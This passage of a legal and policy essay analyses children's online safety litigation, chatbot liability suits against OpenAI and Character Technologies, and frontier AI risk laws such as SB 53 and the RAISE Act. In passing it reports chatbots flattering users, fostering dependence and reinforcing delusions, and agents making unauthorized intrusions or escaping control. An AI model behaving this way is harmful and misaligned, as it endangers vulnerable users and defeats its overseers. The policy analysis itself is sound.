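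Suppose a law requires private default settings on both social networks and taxi apps. To get the whole law struck down, a challenger must show more than interference with the social networks' editorial choices, because the taxi apps may have no editorial choices to protect. A company can instead challenge the law's effect on its own service, but if it wins, the law remains in force for others.

### The risk assessment California could not require

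California's Act adopted the data protection impact assessment (DPIA) from the UK design code, but its version covered content directly. A company had to address eight questions about each product that children were likely to use. One was whether the design could expose children to "harmful, or potentially harmful, content". Others concerned contact with strangers, targeted advertising, features that extend use, and sensitive data. The company then had to write a timed plan to "mitigate or eliminate" the risks before children could use the product.

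In August 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, kept this duty blocked. *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2024) gives two reasons for treating the duty as a regulation of speech. The first is that the duty required companies to give the government their opinions about harm to children. California pointed out that the reports would stay confidential, but the First Amendment can apply even when only the government receives the compelled speech.

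The second reason is that the duty turned companies into censors for the state. California replied that companies only had to reduce risks from their data practices. Its example was a student who researches eating disorders for a school project and then sees more material on the subject because the service has profiled her. The judges thought this example supported NetChoice. A company has to decide which material about eating disorders is harmful before it can tell whether the extra material is a risk, and then has to decide what to block to reduce that risk.

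The court applied strict scrutiny because these were opinions on controversial subjects rather than plain commercial facts. It concluded that California had less restrictive options, such as encouraging companies to offer voluntary filters, teaching families to use them, and enforcing existing criminal laws. It also quoted the American Civil Liberties Union's warning that "potentially harmful" material could include news about school shootings, mental health forums, and a teenager's post about a breakup.

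The worry about censorship is more convincing than the list of alternatives. Few families use parental controls, so voluntary filters would probably protect far fewer children than a duty on the company. But the Act set penalties of up to $7,500 per child for an intentional violation, and a company facing them might well close a mental health forum rather than defend it.

The duty failed even under *Moody*, because it required every company it covered to ask the same question about harmful content. The court sent most of the Act's other provisions back to the trial judge because the judge had not examined the full range of services they applied to.

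There is dispute over how far the ruling threatens other risk assessments. Eric Goldman, a law professor who filed a brief in the case, thought it cast doubt on impact and risk assessments in many laws. *Ninth Circuit Strikes Down Key Part of the CA Age-Appropriate Design Code* (Goldman, 2024) calls such assessments a "trendy pro-censorship regulatory tool" and predicts that the decision will help defeat AI regulation too. The opinion is narrower. The judges wrote that a duty to measure and disclose certain other risks "might not create a problem", and they left open whether California could require an assessment limited to features that prolong use or to the handling of sensitive data.

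### Why "material detriment" was too vague

The trial judge blocked the whole Act again in March 2025, this time because of how it defines the services it covers. The Act applies to services "likely to be accessed by children", and the judge thought a company would have to examine its own content, such as cartoons and music, to find out whether the Act covered its service.

A year later the Ninth Circuit disagreed. *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2026) explains that the definition lists six indicators, any one of which is enough. Two depend on how many children use the service, which a company can learn from audience data without looking at what it publishes. A taxi, ticketing or payment app could qualify this way. NetChoice had focused on companies that publish content and had not produced evidence about other companies, so it had not met its burden under *Moody*.

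The court also lifted the block on age estimation. A company can comply by estimating users' ages or by giving all users the protections meant for children, and neither option requires it to withhold content. California had offered evidence that some methods of estimating age need no additional data. But the certainty a company needs about ages depends on the risks from its "data management practices", and the trial court must still decide whether that phrase reintroduces the blocked questions about harmful content.

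The court kept the injunction on five other provisions. Four limit how companies use children's data. The fifth bans "dark patterns" (interfaces that undermine users' choices) that lead children to give up privacy or do something harmful to them. Two of the five provisions forbid conduct that a company knows, or has reason to know, is "materially detrimental" to a child's health or well-being. California gave clear examples, such as using a child's data to connect them with a sexual predator. The judges were more concerned about less extreme harms, such as lost sleep, distraction and hurt feelings, on which the Act gave no guidance.

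The Act made this worse by referring to detriment to "a child", in the singular, so a company with millions of young users might be liable if one of them reacted badly to a feature that the rest enjoyed.

The other three provisions made exceptions for practices in "the best interests of children". California argued that judges already apply this standard in custody cases. But a family court decides what is best for one child, using evidence about that child's life, while a company would have to decide in advance what was best for every child who might use its product. The judges did not think a standard built for individual cases made clear what the company had to do.

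California also argued that the words "has reason to know" protected companies that could not have foreseen the harm. A knowledge requirement can make a law clearer if it concerns a definite fact, such as whether a customer is under 18, but it helps much less if nobody can say what counts as detriment.

The Act's rule on default settings was not part of this appeal, but it has an exception that also refers to "the best interests of children", so NetChoice could make the same argument against it.

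A dispute over a grace period could still invalidate the rest of the Act. The Act gave companies that substantially complied with the assessment duty 90 days to fix a violation before the state could sue. A court blocked the grace period along with the assessment duty in 2024, and the trial court must now decide whether the legislature would have passed the Act without the grace period. The Act has no severability clause, which would have stated that the rest of the law should survive if a court struck down one part. Such a clause wouldn't have settled the question, but it would have created a presumption in the state's favor.

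### What drafters can learn from the case

Ariel Fox Johnson, a lawyer who filed a brief for Common Sense Media in support of California's Act, reads the 2026 decision as guidance for legislators. Johnson (2026), in *The Ninth Circuit Provides a Potential Roadmap for Future Child Safety Laws*, draws four rules from it:

1. Define the companies a law covers by their audience or design features, not by their content.
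2. If the law requires age estimation, make sure that it protects privacy and gives companies and users a choice of methods.
3. Treat age estimation that triggers extra privacy or safer design differently from age estimation that restricts access to content.
4. Define terms such as "best interests of children", or avoid them.

She notes that Vermont, South Carolina and Nebraska have already passed laws with tighter language.

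NetChoice calls the same ruling a major victory because five of the six provisions it challenged remain blocked, and it says the sixth is "hanging by a thread". The count is fair for the individual provisions in the appeal, but it leaves out the court's refusal to block the whole Act. NetChoice also objects to age estimation, saying that the Act would in effect push websites to collect sensitive documents from everyone and that parents should guide their children's online lives.

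The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, partly agrees with each side. Writing about the 2024 ruling, it welcomed the end of the content assessment but thought legislators could still write "privacy first" laws. It thinks limits on data collection, clear privacy policies and factual reports about data practices have a good chance of surviving review. It disagrees with Johnson about age checks, which it says can block adults from lawful speech and make it hard to stay anonymous.

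The option to protect everyone addresses part of EFF's objection, because a company that chooses it doesn't have to check anyone's age. But companies are likely to choose it only for protections that adults barely notice.

### Three other rulings from 2026

Other appeals courts have let stricter state laws go ahead. Florida bans social media accounts for children under 14 and requires parental consent at 14 and 15. According to the Free Speech Center's *Fla. wins key ruling allowing it to enforce law that targets social* (2026), three Eleventh Circuit judges ruled unanimously on October 14 that Florida can enforce the law while the case continues. They thought the law was probably content-neutral and likely to survive intermediate scrutiny.

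Florida's law covers a platform only if it uses algorithms and has at least one listed feature. The Eleventh Circuit's earlier ruling in the case, *NetChoice v. Uthmeier* (2025), lists autoplay, livestreaming and public counts of likes among these features. The law also applies only if at least 10% of the platform's users under 16 average two hours or more a day on it, according to MediaPost's *Florida Can Enforce Social Media Restrictions*.

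Florida's account ban has fared better in court than California's duty not to harm children, even though the ban restricts a 13-year-old far more. Different courts decided the two cases, so the comparison isn't exact. But the Florida law relies on features and numbers that a company can check, and it doesn't require anyone to decide which content is harmful.

The next day, the same court rejected a challenge to Georgia's parental consent law for lack of evidence. Excerpts that law professor Eugene Volokh published in Reason show that NetChoice had not even listed all of its members covered by the law. The court wrote that it had learned this lesson "the hard way" when the Supreme Court faulted its earlier analysis in *Moody*.

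In June, the Sixth Circuit, which covers Ohio and nearby states, upheld Ohio's parental consent law on different grounds. Judge Eric Clay applied strict scrutiny and found that the law satisfied it, accepting evidence of a "potentially significant connection" between social media and conditions such as depression. *Flawed Appellate Decision Upholding an Online Parental-Consent Mandate Merits Reversal* (Calvert, 2026) argues that the ruling conflicts with a Supreme Court decision on violent video games, which required proof that the speech directly caused harm. Calvert has a point, since researchers still disagree about whether social media causes such harm on average.

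Clay and a second judge also ruled that NetChoice could not assert children's free speech rights, because companies profit from the habits that Ohio wants to curb. The dissenting judge thought the companies' and children's interests overlapped, and Calvert notes that many other courts have let NetChoice assert those rights. If more courts adopt the Ohio ruling, AI companies would also find it harder to challenge chatbot laws on behalf of teenage users.

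### Redrafting "material detriment"

Suppose a legislature wants to keep the aim of California's blocked rule, which would roughly have barred companies from using a child's data in ways that cause the child material detriment. The legislature is worried about lost sleep and compulsive use, and has in mind the assistant that messages a 14-year-old after he has been away for two days to say it has been thinking about his chorus.

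A drafter would start by naming the conduct that causes the harm, so that a court doesn't have to measure the harm itself. The next step is to replace the reaction of "a child" with facts that appear in the company's own records. The knowledge requirement should apply to the user's age, which is a fact, and not to whether the user will suffer. Coverage should depend on audience. The result might read:

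> The operator of an online service may not send a push notification to an account that the operator knows or estimates to belong to a person under 18 if (a) the operator sends it between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. in the user's time zone, or (b) the operator's software triggers it because the user has not opened the service. This rule applies to services on which at least 10% of monthly users are under 18. It does not apply to messages from other people or reminders the user has scheduled.

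An investigator could check compliance with the rule by looking at when notifications arrive, the notification logs and the code that triggers the messages. The company would not have to decide whether an hour of lost sleep is "material". The rule applies whatever the notification says, so a court would probably treat it as content-neutral. It burdens little speech, since a child can read the same message whenever they open the app.

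The two exceptions in the draft depend only on who sent or scheduled the message. An exemption for "important safety messages" would depend on the message's content, which is risky because trial courts have treated other state laws as content-based for exempting sites such as news outlets.

A rule this clear is also much narrower. The company could send the boy an email instead, or greet him with the same line when he returns. The legislature could let a regulator add new features to the list, but a company would always have some time to exploit a gap before the regulator closed it. American drafters are less able than British ones to solve this problem with a broad duty, because a court may block the duty before anyone enforces it.

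### Is a chatbot's reply protected speech?

The bans on flattery and romantic talk in the new chatbot laws regulate what a chatbot says, unlike a limit on notifications. Their constitutionality therefore depends partly on whether a model's output counts as speech under the First Amendment.

In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal trial judge in Florida, refused to dismiss *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother's lawsuit over her son's death. The company had sought dismissal on First Amendment grounds, but Conway said she was not prepared to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech, because the defendants had not explained why words strung together by a language model should qualify. She did allow the company to raise its users' right to receive speech. The parties later settled, so no appeals court reviewed her decision, and it does not bind other judges.

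In *The Disintegration of Free Speech*, Mei (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion about current law. Mei argues that since the 1970s the Supreme Court has increasingly protected control over what a speaker or publisher expresses, and that under this approach AI-generated content remains protected despite its harms, but thinks the doctrine no longer serves its democratic purpose and needs rebuilding.

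If a chatbot's replies did not count as speech, a state might forbid chatbots from criticizing the governor, and millions of people who use them to learn about politics would lose information. This is a strong argument for constitutional protection even if the model has no rights of its own, because readers have an interest in what they may read. Another reason for protection is that the company's employees choose the values and tone they train into the model.

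On the other side, nobody at the company chooses the particular sentences a chatbot produces. In *Moody*, Justice Amy Coney Barrett questioned whether a company expresses anything when it hands a decision to an AI system. Similarly, Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law* reports that a California judge refused to block the state's limits on children's recommendation feeds, ruling that algorithms that predict what users will find interesting are not protected speech. A chatbot's reply is a harder case than a feed because its words can inform or persuade someone by themselves.

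A court could hold that the First Amendment protects most chatbot replies and still uphold some of the new laws. Limits on session length and memory depend little on what the chatbot says, so they might face only intermediate scrutiny. A ban on chatbots claiming to be human regulates content, but the claim is false and can mislead customers, and the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial speech. The state would still have to persuade the court that a conversation with a chatbot is commercial speech, which usually means something like an advertisement.

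New York's ban on flattery is more vulnerable to a constitutional challenge, because it singles out speech for what it expresses and does not define flattery. A company could borrow the reasoning about "hurt feelings" from the California case and argue that the law doesn't say where encouragement becomes flattery. California's Adam's Law is less vulnerable to this argument. Its risk assessment covers "severe" emotional harm to "a reasonable child", so one unusually sensitive user would not determine whether a company broke the law. But deciding what counts as "severe" still requires judgment, and companies must still give an opinion about the effects of words. The state's best reply is that the words come from the company's own product, whereas the blocked DPIA made companies judge what other people had written.

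### Can a state compel reports on catastrophic risk?

California and New York require frontier developers to disclose how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. These duties raise the same question as the DPIA, because they also make a company write about the dangers of its product.

A developer challenging such laws could argue that a risk report is full of opinion. Nobody can observe the probability that a model will contribute to a pandemic, and experts disagree sharply about it. A statement that the remaining risk is acceptable is therefore neither "purely factual" nor "uncontroversial", the two conditions for lenient review. The developer could also cite *X Corp. v. Bonta*, in which the Ninth Circuit ruled in September 2024 that California probably could not make social media companies report how they define and police categories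 such as hate speech. If the state required the developer to reduce the risk, the developer might have to stop the model from providing certain information, which is a content-based restriction.

The state would answer that the 2024 ruling depended on the kind of risk involved. The judges objected to making companies assess whether children would see "disfavored speech". EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Strikes Down Portion of California AADC but Leaves the Rest* (2024), from a privacy group that defended the Act, likewise attributes the problem to the duty's focus on harmful content. A test of whether a model can break into a hospital's network measures what a product can do, much like a crash test. An agent that deletes a company's files overnight is not expressing an idea to anyone. Even when the danger is in words, such as instructions for making a pathogen, preventing mass deaths is about as compelling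 an interest as a state can have.

The state has the better argument for requiring most of what such a report contains, because the tests a developer ran, their results and the safeguards it uses are all facts. That argument does not extend to making the developer say whether the model is safe for society, which is an opinion. "Society" could also cover political persuasion, misinformation and other subjects on which the government should not demand a company's views. Legislators can reduce the constitutional risk by defining the harms narrowly and requiring evidence before conclusions. They could still require the developer to state its threshold for release and whether the model met it, since both are facts about the company's own decisions.

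*Moody* may protect frontier laws less than it protects children's design codes. California's Act covers so many kinds of service that NetChoice struggled to describe them all. A frontier law covers a handful of developers with similar products, so a challenger could show a court nearly every application. This narrow scope spares small companies the cost of compliance, but it would also make a facial challenge easier to bring.

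## What do lawsuits add to duties set in advance?

A lawsuit can hold a company responsible for a harm that no legislator thought to list. A statute that bans late-night notifications doesn't cover an email with the same message, but a family whose child came to harm could sue over either. But the family usually can't sue until the harm has happened, and must then prove what caused it.

### Three kinds of claim

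Suppose the assistant that messages the 14-year-old about his chorus keeps him talking until 3 a.m. for months, and he ends up in hospital. In a negligence case, his parents would have to show that the company owed him a duty of care, that it was less careful than a reasonable company would have been, and that its carelessness caused his injury. The court would look at what the company knew about compulsive use and how it responded.

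Under strict product liability, a maker pays for injuries from a defective product even if it was careful. The Florida Attorney General (2026) relies on two common tests of defective design in a June complaint against OpenAI. A product fails the first if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, and the second if its dangers outweigh its benefits. Plaintiffs often support a claim under the second test by describing a reasonable alternative design. The boy's parents could point to the same assistant without the messages as that alternative. They could also claim that the company failed to warn them.

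Consumer protection law forbids unfair and deceptive business practices. Under Florida's statute, a practice is deceptive if it is "likely to mislead the consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances". A state can usually bring such a case without proving that a product injured a particular child. If a company advertised its assistant as safe for teenagers when its own tests suggested otherwise, the advertisement itself would be the violation. Florida can seek up to $10,000 for each willful violation, including those where the company should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive.

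### Why plaintiffs sue over design

Section 230, a federal law from 1996, generally shields online services from liability for what other people post, so a parent who sues a video app over a self-harm video will probably lose. Plaintiffs therefore sue over features the company built, such as autoplay, endless feeds and notifications, and argue that these would hurt children whatever the videos showed. This approach also helps them with the First Amendment, because they aren't asking the court to punish an idea.

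Section 230 protects a chatbot company less clearly, because the company's own product writes the replies. But a chatbot's design is harder to separate from its content than a video app's autoplay is from its videos, because a chatbot's tendency to flatter exists only in what it says. In its complaint, Florida objects both to features that promote compulsive use, which is a design claim, and to the availability of harmful information such as tips on eating disorders, which is much closer to a content claim.

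### Two verdicts and a settlement

Two juries ruled against social media companies within two days in March 2026. On March 24, a jury in New Mexico found that Meta had violated the state's consumer protection law. State investigators had set up accounts posing as children and recorded what the accounts received. According to Johnson, the state proved that Meta misled consumers about the safety of its products and endangered children. The jury set civil penalties of $375 million.

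The next day, a Los Angeles jury decided *K.G.M. v. Meta*, a test case for many similar claims. The plaintiff, a young woman, said she had become addicted to YouTube and Instagram as a child and that this had damaged her mental health. The jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing their platforms and awarded her $6 million, half of it as punishment. Meta was to pay 70%. Both companies said they would appeal.

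K.G.M. had to prove that the platforms' design contributed to her own illness, and her award was trivial for companies of this size. But New Mexico did not have to prove that any particular child was injured, and it could multiply a modest penalty by thousands of violations.

In August, Meta agreed to settle a far larger case, brought by 48 states, for up to $18 billion over ten years, according to Ortutay, Chan and Huamani in *META REACHES $18B SETTLEMENT WITH STATES*. News From The States' *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B* (2026) gives slightly lower figures. The Wall Street Journal's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement With 48 States Over Child-Safety Claims* (2026) reports that Meta will pay the full amount only if TikTok and YouTube make similar concessions. The settlement needs a court's approval. It does not cover New Mexico, which had already won its own case, or Florida, whose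 attorney general thought the terms too weak.

Meta also agreed to switch off features such as "like" counts and to set a default limit of two hours a day for users under 18, according to ABC News' *Meta settles with states in landmark social media addiction trial* (2026). California's Adam's Law sets the same default daily limit for companion chatbots. The states obtained Meta's limit without passing a statute, and a company that agrees to a limit will find it hard to argue later that the limit violates the First Amendment.

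### Garcia and Raine

Families brought the first prominent cases against chatbot companies. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She alleged that the company had designed its characters to seem human and to draw children into emotional and sexual relationships, without adequate age checks or warnings. The company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's replies. The judge declined to accept that argument at that early stage and allowed the product liability claims to go ahead where they concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas expressed in it. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective.

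Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI over his death in a California state court in August 2025. They alleged that GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, encouraged their son's dependence through its memory, its display of empathy and its tendency to agree with him, and that OpenAI had cut safety testing short to release the model sooner. OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused his death. It said he had thought about suicide for years before using ChatGPT and had broken the terms of use, and that ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help.

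That last figure points to another weakness in the referral counts that California will collect. A chatbot can refer a user to a crisis line 100 times and still do harm in the rest of the conversation.

Product liability can also cover developers that only supply a model to another company, a group the chatbot statutes mostly leave out. The maker of a defective part can be liable when the finished product hurts someone. If a tutoring app ran on another company's model and the model encouraged a child to harm herself, her parents could try to sue the model's developer as well as the company that runs the app. They would first have to persuade the court that a model is a product, a question few courts have considered.

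### The suits by eight states

On October 14, 2026, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state courts. They argue that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust, and that ChatGPT then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violence (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026)). The states treat flattery as the cause of more serious harms. A user who trusts a chatbot that always agrees with him may also trust what it says about his medication.

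The states are suing under consumer protection law. They say OpenAI misled people about ChatGPT's safety and did not adequately disclose risks it knew about. They want civil penalties, damages and court orders changing how ChatGPT works. OpenAI replied that it has parental controls, break reminders and "age-appropriate model protections", and that no system can be perfect. It had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers two months earlier.

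Besides seeking a safer chatbot, some of the states want to restrict the development of self-improving AI models unless OpenAI can demonstrate that the models are aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). Florida had made a similar request two weeks earlier.

### Florida's request to control model development

Florida was the first state to sue OpenAI, on June 1, 2026, and it also sued the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. On September 28 its attorney general, James Uthmeier, requested a temporary injunction, a court order that would apply while the case continues. According to Stan (2026), in *Stop calling it safe*, he wants the court to stop OpenAI from:

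- developing new AI models without independent safety guardrails
- letting minors in Florida use ChatGPT
- collecting data from children under 13 without parental consent and other safeguards
- misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety, reliability and accuracy
- having ChatGPT prolong conversations to keep users engaged, or present itself as human, including by using first-person language

On the last point, Uthmeier wants a judge to impose something like the ban on "I" that New York's legislators dropped from their bill.

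The complaint behind the motion contains ten claims. Four fall under Florida's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, and the rest are negligence, gross negligence, defective design, failure to warn, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance (conduct that harms the health or safety of the community). In one of the four trade practices claims, Florida argues that violating COPPA is an unfair practice under state law, rather than enforcing COPPA directly. A federal judge has sent the case back to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*).

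The request about children's data follows from these claims. Florida alleges that OpenAI knows children under 13 use ChatGPT and can enter false birth dates, but such knowledge may not meet COPPA's "actual knowledge" standard.

The request about new models has a much weaker basis. None of the orders Florida lists at the end of its complaint mentions model development. Florida would have to rely on broader parts of the complaint, such as its allegation that OpenAI offers a dangerous product without adequate safety testing, or its request for an order to halt the threat of future harm from a public nuisance. But the trade practices statute covers "advertising, soliciting, providing, offering, or distributing" a good or service. A model that OpenAI is still training, and that nobody in Florida can use, does not easily fit any of those terms.

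In its product liability claim, Florida also counts human extinction, which it says OpenAI acknowledges is possible, among the dangers it weighs against ChatGPT's benefits. Product liability compensates people for injuries, and this danger has injured nobody. The danger also comes mainly from more capable future models, so it does little to show whether the ChatGPT that Floridians use today is defective.

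Much of Uthmeier's evidence on model development has nothing to do with children. He cites a breach of the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, attempted hacks of US government websites, and an agent's unauthorized access to an Australian health department site. These incidents are good reasons to worry about how OpenAI controls its models, but they don't show that OpenAI deceived a consumer in Florida unless the state can connect them to what the company told the public about safety.

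Jimerson Firm's *What is a temporary injunction and when can a business get one* (2026) lists four tests an applicant must pass before a Florida court will grant a temporary injunction. Here, Florida must be likely to suffer harm that money can't repair and have a substantial likelihood of winning. The threatened harm must also outweigh the harm the order would cause OpenAI, and the order must not work against the public interest. A catastrophe fits the first test well because no payment could repair it. The second test is the main obstacle to controlling model development, because winning on children's data or misleading advertisements would not establish a right to control how OpenAI trains its models.

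Uthmeier answers that OpenAI itself has called for restraint. "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast," the motion reads. *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI had recently paused training on its most capable models until it had better safeguards. But the company says it wants policies for "the entire AI industry — not just one company", and it is right on this point, because an injunction would bind OpenAI while its competitors continued. The court would also have to decide, with no statute to guide it, what counts as an independent guardrail and who is qualified to provide one.

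Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026) lists the motion as under deliberation. If Florida and the eight other states all win orders, nine judges could give OpenAI different instructions about the same model.

### Before or after the harm

Lawsuits are an effective way to obtain internal documents. Each side must hand over relevant evidence, and a trial can make it public, whereas most risk assessments under the UK's Online Safety Act stay between the company and Ofcom. A settlement can end this disclosure early. The states' federal trial against Meta ended in a settlement only a week after it began.

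Suits also compensate people, whereas a regulator's fine goes to the government. Families who can't sue under New York's chatbot law may still be able to bring an ordinary negligence or product liability claim. Suits can also protect adults, whom most of the new chatbot duties leave out. For example, the eight states' case about flattery covers delusional adults as well as lonely teenagers.

The main drawback of lawsuits is delay. The first 29 states sued Meta in 2023 and settled in August 2026, so a child who was 13 when the case began was about 16 when Meta agreed to change its defaults.

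Causation is also hard to prove. Researchers disagree about whether social media harms the average teenager, but a jury in a case like K.G.M.'s only has to decide what contributed to one person's illness. Chatbot cases may be easier because the company often has a record of the whole conversation. The record still can't show what would have happened without the chatbot, which is why OpenAI pointed to Adam Raine's earlier history.

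Liability deals worst with harms that must never happen. If a model helped someone start a pandemic, a verdict years later would not undo the deaths. The threat of a verdict might make a developer more careful beforehand, but only up to a point, because a company can't pay more than it has. Character Technologies went bankrupt in 2026, and the damages from a mass-casualty attack could bankrupt a much larger company. Once the possible damages exceed everything a developer owns, the prospect of an even worse catastrophe gives it no further financial reason for caution.

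Near misses are a related problem because they are excellent warnings but leave nobody with an injury to sue over. If a developer discovered that its agent had almost shut down a hospital's network overnight, a duty to report the incident and fix the cause would apply at once. A state can sometimes sue over a danger before it hurts anyone, as Florida is trying to do, but the judge then has to write the safety rules that a legislature did not.

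### Risk assessments and codes as evidence

Duties set in advance can make later lawsuits stronger. A negligence case depends on what a reasonable company would have done, and a jury knows little about how to test a language model. A published code gives the jury a standard to compare the company's conduct with. A risk assessment can show that the company foresaw the harm. If three developers report testing for emotional dependence and a fourth never did, the fourth will struggle to argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm.

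A company can be found negligent even if it followed common practice. In 1932 a US appeals court held a tugboat owner responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though most owners did not supply radios. The judge, Learned Hand, reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution. An American court could likewise find a chatbot company negligent even if it followed an industry code, unless a statute made the code a safe harbor. Section 49 of the Online Safety Act does this for the duties in that Act.

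Even an unpublished assessment could become evidence in a lawsuit. Under Adam's Law, parents can't sue an operator for failing to write one. But if they sue it for taking no reasonable measures against flattery, their lawyers can request the assessment. An operator that had rated the danger as serious and done nothing would have a weak defense.

But lawsuits may lead companies to write less down. Florida's complaint cites OpenAI's own public account of how GPT-4o became sycophantic, and the state's motion relies partly on incidents that OpenAI disclosed. A developer that never investigated its model would have given Florida less to cite. Legislators can reduce this incentive by specifying what an assessment must contain, so that omitting any of it is a violation. They could also adapt a rule that American courts apply to repairs. If a landlord fixes a broken stair after someone falls, the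 injured person generally can't use the repair to prove negligence, because otherwise landlords might leave stairs broken. A similar rule could protect a developer's prompt report of a near miss while leaving the underlying test results and logs available as evidence.

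## Can mandatory risk assessments and audits work for frontier models?

A legislature can require a frontier developer to look for dangers before anyone is hurt. California and the EU already make large developers assess catastrophic risks, and New York will do the same from January 1, 2027. These duties can make a company disclose evidence and hold it to its own published rules. They accomplish less for dangers that nobody can reliably measure, such as misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developer did not intend and may hide them.

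### What frontier rules already require

California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, covers developers that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model, including any later fine-tuning. Its heaviest duties fall on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists four duties for these larger developers: publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risk, publishing a report on each new model before others can use it, sending risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and reporting critical safety incidents. The risk assessments cover the developer's internal use of its models and are confidential.

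The maximum penalty for a violation is $1 million, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer just above the revenue threshold.

The law defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly. According to a California State Assembly analysis, a frontier model must materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. Under *California SB 53* (2025), the harm must occur in a single incident. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped the control of its developer or user. A chatbot that contributed to many separate deaths would fall outside the definition, because no single incident would be large enough.

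New York's RAISE Act began as a more distinctive law but now resembles California's. The governor signed the final version on March 27, 2026. The state now identifies large developers by revenue instead of computation, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Some differences remain. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services can write rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). That office could specify what a good assessment contains without another statute. According to Davis Polk, the attorney general can also enforce parts of the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

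The EU's AI Act covers more models than California's law. It presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers can demonstrate compliance by following the safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). A developer that signs the chapter must assess the risks of weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of human control, and harmful manipulation, and look for other risks. It may proceed only if it judges the remaining risk acceptable under criteria it set beforehand. It sends a report on each model to the Commission's AI Office around the time of release, but the public sees at most a summary.

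The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Following the code helps a developer show that it has complied but isn't conclusive proof, unlike following a code under section 49 of the UK's Online Safety Act.

The White House Accord of September 29, 2026 has no legal force. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, describe its commitments as voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns xAI, have since agreed on dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that each company will form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by December 31. Minimum internal standards for technical controls are due by January 31, 2027, and a committee of independent board members should aim to meet by then to review compliance. The auditors have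 no deadline for finishing their work.

Congress has three major proposals to consider. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release, much as Wood proposes for high-risk children's services. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for some unintended actions of their models.

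### The children's model, step by step

Frontier rules follow roughly the same sequence as children's safety rules, but they leave more to the company.

| Step | Children's rules | Frontier rules |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Children are likely to use the service | The model took a lot of computation to train, and in the American laws the developer is large |
| List of harms | Long, from poor sleep to self-harm, with room for others | A few catastrophes, with an open-ended search only in the EU |
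| Evidence | Ofcom supplies risk factors, and California makes operators justify relying only on public benchmarks | The developer chooses its tests and describes them |
| Mitigation | Proportionate or reasonable measures, often with an official code | The developer's own framework or criteria |
| Publication | Most UK assessments stay private, and California requires a general safety policy | Frameworks and model reports are public in California and New York |
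| Outside check | Audits every year under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) and every two years under Adam's Law | No required audit in California or New York; the EU code calls for outside evaluators, with exceptions |
| Review after change | Before a significant change to the service | With each new or substantially modified model |

The trigger works well for frontier models because it doesn't depend on who the users are. The short list of harms is also defensible, because a developer can study three or four catastrophes in depth and because narrow definitions reduce the First Amendment risk.

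Mitigation is the weak step. SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with its own framework, so a company that promises to pause under certain conditions and doesn't has broken the law. But the company writes that promise itself, as it does under the UK design code's standard on published policies, and it can lawfully switch to a weaker one if the original becomes inconvenient.

According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode accused Anthropic of being the first company to create a separate, weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its main safety policy, and wrote that the framework contains nothing binding on internal use of models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the arrangement as necessary for flexibility. That is a fair reason to keep a policy easy to revise in a young field, but the arrangement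 also means that the company advertises a stronger policy than the one the law enforces. A legislature could prevent this by specifying what every framework must cover, including internal use.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report that goes well beyond what SB 53 requires. The report is 186 pages long, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). If this report falls short, a shorter statutory filing probably would too.

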